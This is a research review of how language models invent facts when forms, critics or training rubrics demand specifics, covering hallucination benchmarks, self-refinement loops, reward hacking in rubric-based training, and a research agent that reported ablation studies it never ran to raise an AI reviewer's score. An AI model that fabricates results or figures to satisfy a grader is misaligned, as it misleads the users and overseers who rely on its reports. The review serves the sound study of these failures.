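A model had to invent any definite claim about the replies, so a simple program could score the forms by checking whether the model had filled in the fields. The prose answers needed an AI grader, which agreed with a second AI grader 93% of the time. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction, with 40 trials per format in most cases.

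| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (usually refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused) |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. Its prose answers almost always noted that it had no replies to go on, and it used the "insufficient evidence" option every time. On the required form, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. It could detect that the evidence was missing, so a failure to detect this doesn't explain why it made up findings.

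Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The results support this for GPT-5.5 but not for every model. Most of the open models already invented a reaction in nearly every prose answer, so the required fields could barely raise the rate. Haiku invented a reaction in about half of its prose answers, but always refused to fill in the required form and explained why it couldn't do so honestly.

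Eight of the nine open models still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials when they could answer "insufficient evidence". Only Gemma 4 26B used the option with any regularity. Usman then tested five open models with software that blocks any output that doesn't fit the form, but still allows "insufficient evidence". In 200 trials, the models used the option 12 times for how controversial the post was, a less important field, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. So at least some of them could produce the phrase. Usman takes its absence from the more important fields as a sign that the models avoid conceding, but they may just be filling in the form the way such forms usually look.

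As a control, Usman added three replies that agreed with each other, which made a definite answer correct. The AI grader didn't flag any of the prose answers to these posts as invented, so it wasn't simply penalising confident summaries.

### Fields with no room for a hedge

Usman's second test used 20 customer support tickets. Each listed details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or on the form with the option, and invented something on every required form.

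This time, Usman scored each field separately. GPT-5.5 made up the customer's sentiment on all 20 tickets and the list of complaints on three, but it never made up a quote, writing "no quote available" instead. This contradicts the abstract, which says that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard". The quote field accepted any text, so the model could write that it had no quote, whereas the sentiment field accepted only words from a fixed list.

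Whether a field leaves room for a hedge probably explains much of this difference, but the fields also differ in how much evidence the model had. A customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts may well be "frustrated", so that answer is a reasonable guess presented as an observation, whereas the ticket gives no basis for a word-for-word quote. Asking for the sentiment in a free-text field would separate the two explanations.

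None of the three Claude models invented details about the customers in any format. Haiku and Sonnet wrote prose refusals instead of filling in the required form, and Opus returned a small form of its own with the status "insufficient_data". When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals did not come from a general reluctance to fill in forms. But Sonnet, which refused every required ticket form, had filled in 90% of the equivalent forms about social media posts, so a model's honesty on one subject does not reliably predict its honesty on another.

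Usman also tried telling the models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this cut invention from 39% to 4%. On the required form, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 stopped inventing sentiment and left the fields empty, while Opus avoided inventing it with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, but for GPT-5.5 the form's demand for an answer clearly outweighed an explicit instruction to be honest.

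### What the request takes for granted

Models can avoid inventing facts when asked plain questions about a text in front of them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models a made-up encyclopedia of star systems, guilds and creatures and asked for facts it didn't contain. None of the 5,760 replies invented one. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 had invented reactions in half of its prose answers in Usman's experiment. Some models also declined many answerable questions when the text was very long, but with shorter texts they answered almost every such question correctly, so blanket refusal can't explain the whole result.

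Models invent information more often when the request assumes that the missing information exists. Siddharth Vohra, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images without attaching any. According to the university's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), about 18% of nearly 11,700 replies gave a diagnosis anyway. The invented diagnoses varied with the description of the patient. For instance, GPT-5 diagnosed sarcoidosis in about 77% of young Black patients when asked about a chest X-ray.

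*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 impossible programming requests, such as requests to use a software package that doesn't exist. The models wrote baseless code in 54% of cases, and two thirds of those replies contained no warning. They caught 86% of misspelled package names, but wrote code for 94% of fictional packages with plausible names.

The rate of invention was 21 percentage points higher for requests phrased as routine work than for those phrased as questions. Each task appeared in only one phrasing, so the comparison is between different tasks, although the researchers assigned the phrasings roughly at random. "Give a precise statistic" is also phrased as routine work, and it presupposes that a statistic exists.

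In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, with volume, issue and page numbers. Niimi also instructed the models, "All fields must be filled in." Complying honestly was hard because many of the best-known papers in these areas appeared at conferences rather than in journals.

Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's entries were conference papers or preprints, which broke the rules but usually described something real. With reasoning, that share fell to 13%, but the share of real papers passed off as journal articles rose from 4.8% to 10.8%. In one entry, the model listed a conference paper as an IEEE journal article and made up a volume, issue and page range.

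Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect. This is too harsh on GPT-5.2, since most of its extra compliance came from listing real journal articles and its fully accurate entries rose from 140 to 166 out of 250. It fits Gemini better, since its accurate entries fell from 158 to 123 and its wholly invented ones rose from 15 to 30. Niimi didn't include a version without the demand for complete fields, so the experiment measures the effect of reasoning under that demand, not the effect of the demand itself.

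### Pressure to give a number

De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used recordings of people reading neutral sentences, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. They gave seven models only the transcripts and required them to rate each speaker's pain from 1 to 10.

The researchers first checked that the transcripts held no clues about pain. They trained simple classifiers to detect it and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the sound of the voice scored 0.62, and one using the words scored 0.49.

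When the prompt allowed the models to decline, six of the seven declined at least 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 91% of the time. The researchers then told the models that a physician needed a rating immediately and that "Refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow". They tried three wordings of this demand on 51 transcripts. The answer form still had fields for abstaining and for confidence, and the researchers counted a score as confident if the model reported confidence of 0.7 or more.

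| Model | Declined under pressure (range across wordings) | Gave a confident score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% (92–100%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% (90–100%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% (29–100%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% (14–92%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% (18–100%) | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% (29–45%) | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% (0–45%) | 76% |

GPT-5.2 gave a number in 43% of trials, but almost always with low confidence. A forced number labelled as a guess isn't fabricated precision, but the label only helps if it stays with the number. A hospital system that copied only the score into a patient's record would lose the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B are more worrying because they often gave invented scores with high confidence. Gemini's behaviour without pressure had given no sign that it would do this.

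Results from a single wording of the demand can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 declined between 18% and 100% of the time, depending on the wording.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, found similar sensitivity in a different task. They took questions that small open models had answered correctly in two phrasings, then had a user insist on a wrong answer. They compared 12 independently written challenges with their own standard one. On average, Qwen 3.5 4B gave in to the new challenges 13 percentage points less often than to the standard one, Llama 3.2 3B 22 points less often, and an 8B DeepSeek model 29 points less often. Qwen's rate of giving in to individual wordings ranged from 22 points below its rate for the standard challenge to 8 points above it.

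These models were abandoning answers they knew rather than making up answers they didn't know, and each average comes from only 23 to 37 questions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any rate measured with one wording, including GPT-5.5's 100% on Usman's forms.

*Tone Matters* (2026) tested image-reading models on questions with no true answer. It reports that stronger prompts generally increased fabrication, but that the most coercive ones could instead lead to refusals or less confident answers.

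### When the request comes with a number

A critic who asks for a figure might also suggest one, as in "isn't it nearer half?" De and Pavuluri tried something similar by having the user say that the speaker's pain was about 8 out of 10. Llama 3.1 8B then gave a confident score 99% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 42%.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a sales problem that doesn't include a price. When the question adds that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model correctly replies that nobody can work out the total. When it adds that Jones charges $3 per item, the model calculates a total of $42 without comment. Accepting a user's premise is often sensible, but in other examples models attributed the added figure to a source passage that didn't contain it. A critic's guess could enter the clinic memo the same way and be credited to the writer's notes.

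Market data can also lead models to answer questions that the data can't settle. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. They could give a probability, search the web or decline. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a panel of market indicators.

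In a separate experiment, models gave a probability 37.6% of the time when shown a panel of real figures, 36.8% when the figures were from the wrong date, and 24.5% when the panel was shorter. Results varied widely between models. The three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, while both OpenAI models nearly always gave a probability and several others never did.

Aggarwal counts every probability as a failure to decline, which overstates the problem. With the full panel, the probabilities were on average less than 8 points from 50%, and only 7.5% of replies were 15 or more points away. "52%" is a fair description of a near coin flip, and by Lewis's argument about honest estimates, there is nothing wrong with giving that answer. But the panels did some harm, because the probabilities the models gave after seeing them were less accurate than always answering 50%.

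Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline such questions, and it became less reliable when the answer format left no room for reasoning. The same problem might contribute to models inventing answers on forms. It can't be the main reason for GPT-5.5's results, because that model invented nothing on the form that offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer.

### From a form to a memo

The critic's instruction to "give a precise statistic" resembles a required field if the critic treats a missing figure as a failure. A yes-or-no rubric item such as "includes a percentage" would resemble one even more closely.

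But a memo is prose, so the writer can always add "no survey figure is available". GPT-5.5 did the equivalent in the quote field, so its 100% rate on required forms probably overstates how often it would invent details in a revision. Its 2% rate in prose may understate this, because that question put no pressure on the model. The freedom to hedge offers less protection with models like Sonnet 4.6, which invented reactions even in prose.

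The clinic writer also has some idea of the answer, whereas Usman's models had no replies to read and De and Pavuluri's had no information about pain. So these experiments can't show whether a writer with partial knowledge would give an honest range or an invented exact figure. They also don't show whether a writer that declines the first request would give in after several rounds of revision.

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in these experiments, on multiple-choice medical questions. For 162 of them, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose it only 8.6% of the time. Nobody had warned it that some questions might be unanswerable, and exam questions normally have an answer, so the result may apply more to exams than to memos. Still, it shows that a recent model can fail to choose such an option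 when it is correct. The newest models in Usman's tests are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and those in the pain study are GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus responded so differently to the same form that results for one model are weak evidence about its successors.

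## Experiments on whole loops, in use and in training

Researchers have to run the whole loop, not just a single request, to see what happens when a critic reads the new draft and asks again. Some run it on a finished model, which the criticism doesn't permanently change. Others use the critic's scores to train the model, so that it learns to produce whatever scores well.

### An essay loop that mainly impressed its own critic

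In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested a loop for reward hacking, in which a score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. Either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and critic, revising each essay five times. In each round, the critic scored the latest version from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements.

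The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody scored two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the critic's overall scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Human scores kept rising only for grammar. For depth, detail and style, they levelled off after the first revision or fell in the last few revisions. With GPT-4, the critic's scores were also too high, but the human scores were still rising at the end.

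Much of the gap seems to come from the history that the author and critic share. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was given one essay at a time produced scores close to the human ones. The gap between the critic's scores and the human ones was largest when both roles had the previous three rounds in context, and it was not statistically significant when they had different numbers of rounds. A fresh copy might be a better final grader for the clinic memo, but its scores wouldn't show whether 47.3% was true.

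Pan and colleagues did not check the essays for invented facts, but one of the two runs they print in full contains some. GPT-4 began with a short essay of general advice about happiness. The critic asked for "specific examples or personal anecdotes". The first revision had none, so the critic asked again, and the second revision added an anecdote about a lonely semester at college, which the original essay had not mentioned. The critic praised the anecdote and said more would help. The third revision added a best friend named Lisa, a successful lawyer, and quoted her advice.

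Over those two revisions, the critic's score for detail rose from 8 to 9 and then to 10. Both stories stayed in every later version, and the critic kept praising them. The theory predicts this build-up when a critic asks for missing detail and never questions unsupported detail. The writer also supplied on the second request what it had not supplied on the first.

The writer invented specifics under pressure in only one of the two printed runs, though, and the scores were noisy. In the other run, GPT-3.5's critic gave essentially the same text 9 for detail in one round and 7 in the next. The critic's feedback then included a question about exactly how the student had won the team's trust. The revision was wordier, with general reflections on leadership but no new events.

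### What later rounds add

The essay study compares later versions with the first draft, so it can't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of writing another version. Tao and colleagues tested this distinction on short answers. In one condition, five models answered each question afresh. In the other, they saw their earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. The researchers ran each condition ten times, and neither included a critic's comments or new evidence.

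On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, seeing the earlier answer made no significant difference to the accuracy of four of the models and lowered that of the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 82.9% to 80.9%. All five models did worse at guessing a film's rating from the text of a review, with squared errors 8% to 29% larger. On questions about the timing of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly, from 53.0% to 54.8%, although Tao and colleagues write that they never saw a significant improvement.

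More rounds didn't help. In runs of up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, almost all the change came in the first revision. After revising, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 1.1.

Tao and colleagues attribute these results to the lack of new information. That can't be the whole explanation, because people improved from 83% to 88% on the multiple-choice questions under the same protocol. People may have left more of what they knew out of their first answers.

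In another experiment, which is closer to what a critic does, the researchers told the models whether each answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one. Three options remained after a wrong answer, so guessing would fix a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, while the Mistral and Llama models fixed only 17%.

In the clinic memo, even a critic who correctly objects that 47.3% is wrong may only get another guess, and the writer has far more than three other percentages to choose from.

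These experiments provide little evidence about invented detail, because a model choosing between fixed options can't add any. When a model revises a memo, five rounds can add many specifics without making the memo more accurate.

### What a compulsory complaint risks

Pan and colleagues told their GPT-4 critic to suggest improvements even when an essay was already good. In the round where it gave the happiness essay 10 for everything, it still asked for more vivid, sensory language.

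Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version of this rule in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. Working at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company, they wanted more dependable answers from GPT-5. They have the model write a draft, list exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, and revise the draft to fix all three. They set a number so that the critic couldn't return an empty critique, a problem seen in Self-Refine's feedback on mathematics.

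GPT-5 judged the revised version better in all ten trials. This is weak evidence, because the model was grading its own revisions and every trial used the same request for a software project plan. Freeman and colleagues call these results exploratory. They did not test a critic that could list fewer than three flaws, so the trials can't show whether requiring at least three helped.

If a draft has fewer than three faults that the critic can find, the critic has to fill the quota with complaints that are trivial or wrong, and the writer has to act on them anyway. Missing detail is probably the easiest complaint to make, because almost any sentence could be more specific. Over five rounds, a quota of three produces fifteen complaints about the clinic memo, however good the memo is.

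Tao and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of pressure does harm. Their standard instructions for the film reviews asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When they instead told it to change the rating only if it found a specific error, it revised much less often and lost less accuracy, though it still lost some. Rating films is very different from inventing statistics, but the result suggests that a critic should be free to say that nothing needs changing.

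### Critics that can see evidence

Loops work better when the critic can check the draft against something. In *Fine-Refine* (Chen, Gan and Purver, 2026), the critic splits a conversational reply into single statements, about eight on average, and retrieves four Wikipedia passages for each. It labels each statement as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information to judge, and scores its fluency. The writer revises the reply using these labels, and the loop repeats three times.

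In one example, a user asks which teams played in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano, the football championship of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The draft names Bahia, Cuiabá Esporte Clube and Esporte Clube Bahia. The passage retrieved for Cuiabá places the club in a different state, Mato Grosso. After the critic's feedback, the revised reply is less detailed and names only Bahia.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with a fact score, which is the number of statements the evidence supports divided by the number it either supports or contradicts. The biggest gain was 7.63 points, for the model Qwen3-8B. But the score leaves out statements that the evidence can't settle, so a loop can raise the score while adding claims that nobody can check. For one of the two sets of conversations, the table shows the fact score and the share of statements that were checkable. The last column multiplies the two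 to estimate the share of all statements that the evidence supports.

| Model | Version | Fact score | Not enough evidence | Supported, of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | First reply | 77.4% | 50.3% | 38% |
| | Self-Refine | 79.7% | 63.1% | 29% |
| | Fine-Refine | 80.6% | 46.0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First reply | 79.7% | 50.6% | 39% |
| | Self-Refine | 81.7% | 61.2% | 32% |
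| | Fine-Refine | 85.9% | 41.6% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | First reply | 73.2% | 54.3% | 33% |
| | Self-Refine | 75.7% | 62.0% | 29% |
| | Fine-Refine | 80.9% | 48.4% | 42% |

Self-Refine improved all three models' accuracy by about two points on the fact score. But it also raised the share of statements that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted by 8 to 13 points, so a smaller share of the final reply was supported. This result comes closest in this section to showing that a loop adds unsupported material. Part of the reason may be that the original Self-Refine critic scored replies for being specific and informative.

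Three things limit what this proves. A statement can be true and still be missing from four Wikipedia passages. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with unguided retries. And in the Self-Refine runs with Qwen3-8B, the rating for fitting the conversation fell from 2.9 to 1.0 after one round and returned to 2.9 after the second, which looks more like a formatting fault than a real change in quality.

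Chen and colleagues also gave the Self-Refine critic the same Wikipedia passages, along with a judgment of whether the reply was factual, but only for the reply as a whole. Access to evidence was therefore not enough. A test with a single round of revision supports this. Feedback on the whole reply raised Qwen3-8B's fact score from 73.2% to 74.4%, while factual feedback on each statement raised it to 79.4%.

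In another example, the loop corrected "There are 36 signs in the decan" to "There are 36 decans" (groups of stars in ancient Egyptian astronomy). An AI grader's scores then fell from 2.56 to 2.02 for naturalness and from 2.99 to 2.04 for fitting the conversation. A loop that returned the version with the best conversation scores would have kept the error.

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) used a small trained detector as the critic. The writer, Llama 4 Scout, answered questions by choosing entries from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entries. The detector flagged answers that looked wrong, and the writer tried again, up to five times. The writer's F1 score, which falls when it includes wrong answers or leaves out right ones, rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points on three sets of questions. Most of the gain came in the first revision.

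The detector was trained on questions with known answers, so it added information that the writer lacked. Sawczyn and colleagues do not report comparing the method with unguided retries, so some of the gain could come from trying again. The writer also had to choose from entries already in the graph, so it could not invent one.

General-purpose models made worse critics, even when given the graph. GPT-5-mini caught only 45% of the wrong answers on one set of questions, although it also had the writer's reasoning and cited facts. In the expected-score model for the clinic memo, the invented figure scored higher than the honest range unless the critic caught at least about 53% of errors. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a critic can evidently miss many errors even when it has the evidence.

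A request for more detail is safest when the critic bases it on a source the writer can also read. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop for summaries. The critic writes questions about the important points in a document and checks whether the summary answers them. Unanswered questions become requests for more detail. The critic also turns the summary's claims into questions, answers them from the document, and reports any mismatch along with the document's answer.

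Nguyen and colleagues report increases of up to 84% in coverage and 47% in factual consistency for summaries that started out poor. These are the best cases, and poor summaries have the most room to improve. Still, the loop raised both measures, which suggests that a critic can ask for more detail without reducing accuracy if the writer, unlike the clinic writer, has a document containing that detail.

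### When the critic is a rubric used in training

Developers also use rubrics to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what models learn from this. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and an AI grader, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met.

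Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. If the verifier decides that the criterion describes the answer, g_k is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

R = [Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k|(1 − g_k) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w_k|.

R runs from 0 to 1. An answer earns credit for each good thing it includes and each bad thing it avoids.

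Suppose a rubric for the clinic memo gives 5 points for stating what percentage of clinics take online bookings, 4 for explaining why they do, and −1 for using unsupported figures, scored as one point earned for avoiding them. A memo with a good explanation and the invented "47.3%" scores (5 + 4)/10 = 0.9. If a range doesn't count as a percentage, a memo with the same explanation and "one third to two thirds" scores (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. The memo with the invented figure scores higher even though the verifier has applied every criterion correctly.

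A training run can therefore go wrong because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these two causes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, separately on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, evaluated the results. The strong verifier agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields, and the weak one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

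At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and measured what share of them all three panel models rejected, counting heavier criteria more. With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, show a similar difference. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277 as training continued. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316. Two larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, learned to exploit the weak verifier at about the same rate as the smaller model.

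Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 of the verifiers' mistakes, all of which let a writer say less than the rubric required. In 36%, the verifier gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim. This pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which weak critics reward precision. However, the count would seldom include invented facts, because most criteria concern only whether the answer contains something.

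### A rubric that rewards inclusion

With the strong verifier, the rubric's weakness became easier to see. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the medical model before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when grading without the rubric. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a 1-to-7 scale.

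| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. All three panel models agreed on the direction of both changes, but no people compared the answers. The instructions for grading without the rubric also favored accuracy. The panel had to count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it helps explain why the two verdicts differed so much.

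To find out why the trained model had changed this way, the researchers classified 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward an answer for including something (facts, lists, disclaimers or matters of style) carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that check whether the answer is correct, or that require it to leave something out, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Training raised the model's success rate on the inclusion items from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on the correctness and omission items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

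Items that require a specific assertion carried 49.4% of the total weight. One such item requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Because the rubric already contains the fact, a made-up alternative would earn nothing from a careful verifier. The clinic critic's demand for a statistic lacks this safeguard, since any number would satisfy a criterion like "includes a percentage."

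A rubric of specific facts can still encourage guessing. The model writes its answer without access to the rubric, so it can't select only the facts that will earn credit. If a relevant-sounding claim might match an item and a wrong claim barely lowers the score, the best policy is to include as many claims as possible. Consistent with this, the trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

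The evidence on errors fits this explanation better than it fits a growing habit of fabrication. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight stages of training. For a given prompt, the answers tended to contain more incorrect claims at stages where they met more inclusion items (a correlation of 0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of items met (−0.01). The answers had more errors because they made more claims, and each claim was about as reliable as before. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, by contrast, instructions to supply facts lowered the share of claims that were accurate.

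Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these findings are correlational. They did not train a model on a rubric with different weights, so they can't say that the emphasis on inclusion caused the decline. They also ran each training setup only once, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance.

### Repairs to rubric training

A stronger verifier is the repair with the most direct evidence. In ratings without the rubric, training with the weak verifier lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong verifier lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. The strong verifier therefore prevented more than half of the decline in both fields, but even in science the model trained with it won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

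Another repair is to stop training before the model learns to exploit the verifier. The verifier's own score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how probable the model would consider those same answers with and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), the measure is the average of

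Δ = ℓ(without the rubric) − ℓ(with the rubric).

Δ is usually negative, because the answers are more probable when the rubric is in the model's context. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak verifier, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, then levelled off or fell. A developer could therefore use Δ to stop training at about the right time without running a panel of stronger models.

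However, this measure can't detect anything the rubric leaves out, because it compares the model's usual answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric rewards unsupported percentages, Δ will move toward zero as the model learns to supply them.

Changing the rubric would address that problem directly. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest shifting weight between categories, adding penalties for particular faults, or updating the rubric during training as new faults appear. In the clinic example, the honest range would score higher only if the penalty for unsupported figures exceeded the 5 points for stating a percentage.

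Results on HealthBench hint that balance matters. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its rubric weight to correctness and things to avoid. On its questions, the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the training rubrics, and factual correctness fell by only 0.42 points. But the same trained model produced both results, and the questions differed too. The comparison suggests that a more balanced rubric measures quality better, but not that training on one would produce a more accurate model.

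### Varying only the demand for precision

None of these studies varied only the critic's demand for precision and measured whether the new details were true. Pan and colleagues varied how much history the author and critic could see. Chen and colleagues varied how the critic presented its evidence, and Mahmoud and colleagues varied the verifier but kept the rubrics the same.

The experiment would be fairly simple to run. It needs several hundred statistics that the researchers have but that are absent from the model's training data, such as results from unpublished surveys. For each one, the model receives notes and a draft with one vague sentence, like "many small clinics now take bookings online". The notes come in three versions. One gives the exact figure, one contains scattered reports that support only a range, and one has nothing on the subject. Every draft then goes through four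 conditions.

| What the writer receives | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| "Give a precise statistic." | The demand for precision |
| "Give the most precise figure your notes support, or say there is none." | The same demand with an honest way out |
| "Make this sentence clearer." | Revision without a demand for detail |
| No comment, only the original task again | Another try |

The researchers should write the comments themselves, because a model critic might change other things between conditions. They should also use several wordings of each comment, since the experiments on missing facts found that small changes in wording can have large effects. Repeating the comment for up to five rounds would show whether writers that refuse at first give in later.

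The main outcome is the share of revisions with a figure more exact than the notes support. The researchers would also record how far each figure is from the truth and how often the writer leaves out a figure that the notes contain. Without the last measure, a model that gave no figures would look perfect. Detecting a rise in unsupported figures from 10% to 15% would take roughly 700 drafts per condition.

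If "Give a precise statistic" produced many more unsupported figures than the other three conditions, the demand for a statistic would be the cause, and letting the model say it has none would be an easy remedy. If "Make this sentence clearer" produced almost as many, the cause would be revision more generally. If the figures also appeared when the model simply tried again, the critic would contribute little to the problem.

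Researchers could also use these drafts in the grader test proposed earlier and have both people and AI graders score the unsupported figures and the honest ranges.

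## Reports from AI systems that revise scientific papers

Some AI systems carry out a research project, write a paper about it, and revise the paper using comments from an AI reviewer. These systems are the closest observed case of a critic rewarding invented detail, because reviewers of scientific papers routinely ask for more evidence and usually see only the manuscript. Developers built the systems to do research, not to study fabrication, so most of the evidence comes from reports that each describe one system.

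### Invented ablation studies

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on a student's first research project. The system receives a published machine learning paper and its code, looks for a weakness, edits the code until the results beat the original, and writes a new paper. The experiments include ablation studies, which remove or change one component of a method at a time to see how much it matters.

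Once the experiments are finished, a writing agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code drafts the manuscript and revises it over three rounds. In each round, AI reviewers based on GPT-4o assess the manuscript using a major conference's review format, and the agent acts on their comments.

During development, a reviewer would comment that "validation through thorough ablation studies is insufficient". The agent often responded by reporting ablation studies it had never run, and the review score went up. The reviewer had no reliable way to notice, because it couldn't see the result files. To catch this, a person would have had to compare the manuscript with those files by hand.

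This is very close to the clinic memo. The request is reasonable, but the writer can't meet it honestly, and the critic can't tell a real answer from an invented one. This case is arguably worse, because an ablation study usually requires a whole table of exact figures.

The report supports both claims, since the grader rewarded the made-up studies and they followed a critic's comment. But Miyai and colleagues give no frequency beyond "often". They don't report how much the score rose, or what the same revision would have scored without the made-up studies, so other edits may explain part of the increase. They also don't compare these revisions with ones made without the critic's comment.

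The report is good evidence that this can happen, because developers have little reason to exaggerate a fault in their own system. It is poor evidence of how often it happens, because developers write up a striking failure but not an honest reply to the same comment. They could feasibly have counted the cases, since the final evaluation used 18 papers with three rounds each, or 54 rounds of reviewer comments. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of AI in research and peer review, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that showing a system can do something doesn't show how widespread the behavior is.

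The nearest available rate is a broader one from *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which gives research agents tasks that they can't properly complete or that the evidence doesn't support. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34.2% of 231 runs on the benchmark failed or produced flawed work. That figure combines different faults, and the tasks were designed to tempt the agents.

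### Higher scores and more invented numbers

Miyai and colleagues also noticed a mismatch between scores and accuracy. The system wrote six papers from each of three published ones, and an author who knew the original work chose the best of each six after examining the text, results and code. DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer that had not guided the revisions, scored all 18. In one group, the chosen paper scored 6 out of 10, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50. Miyai and colleagues read the higher-scoring papers and found more invented numbers and claims in them.

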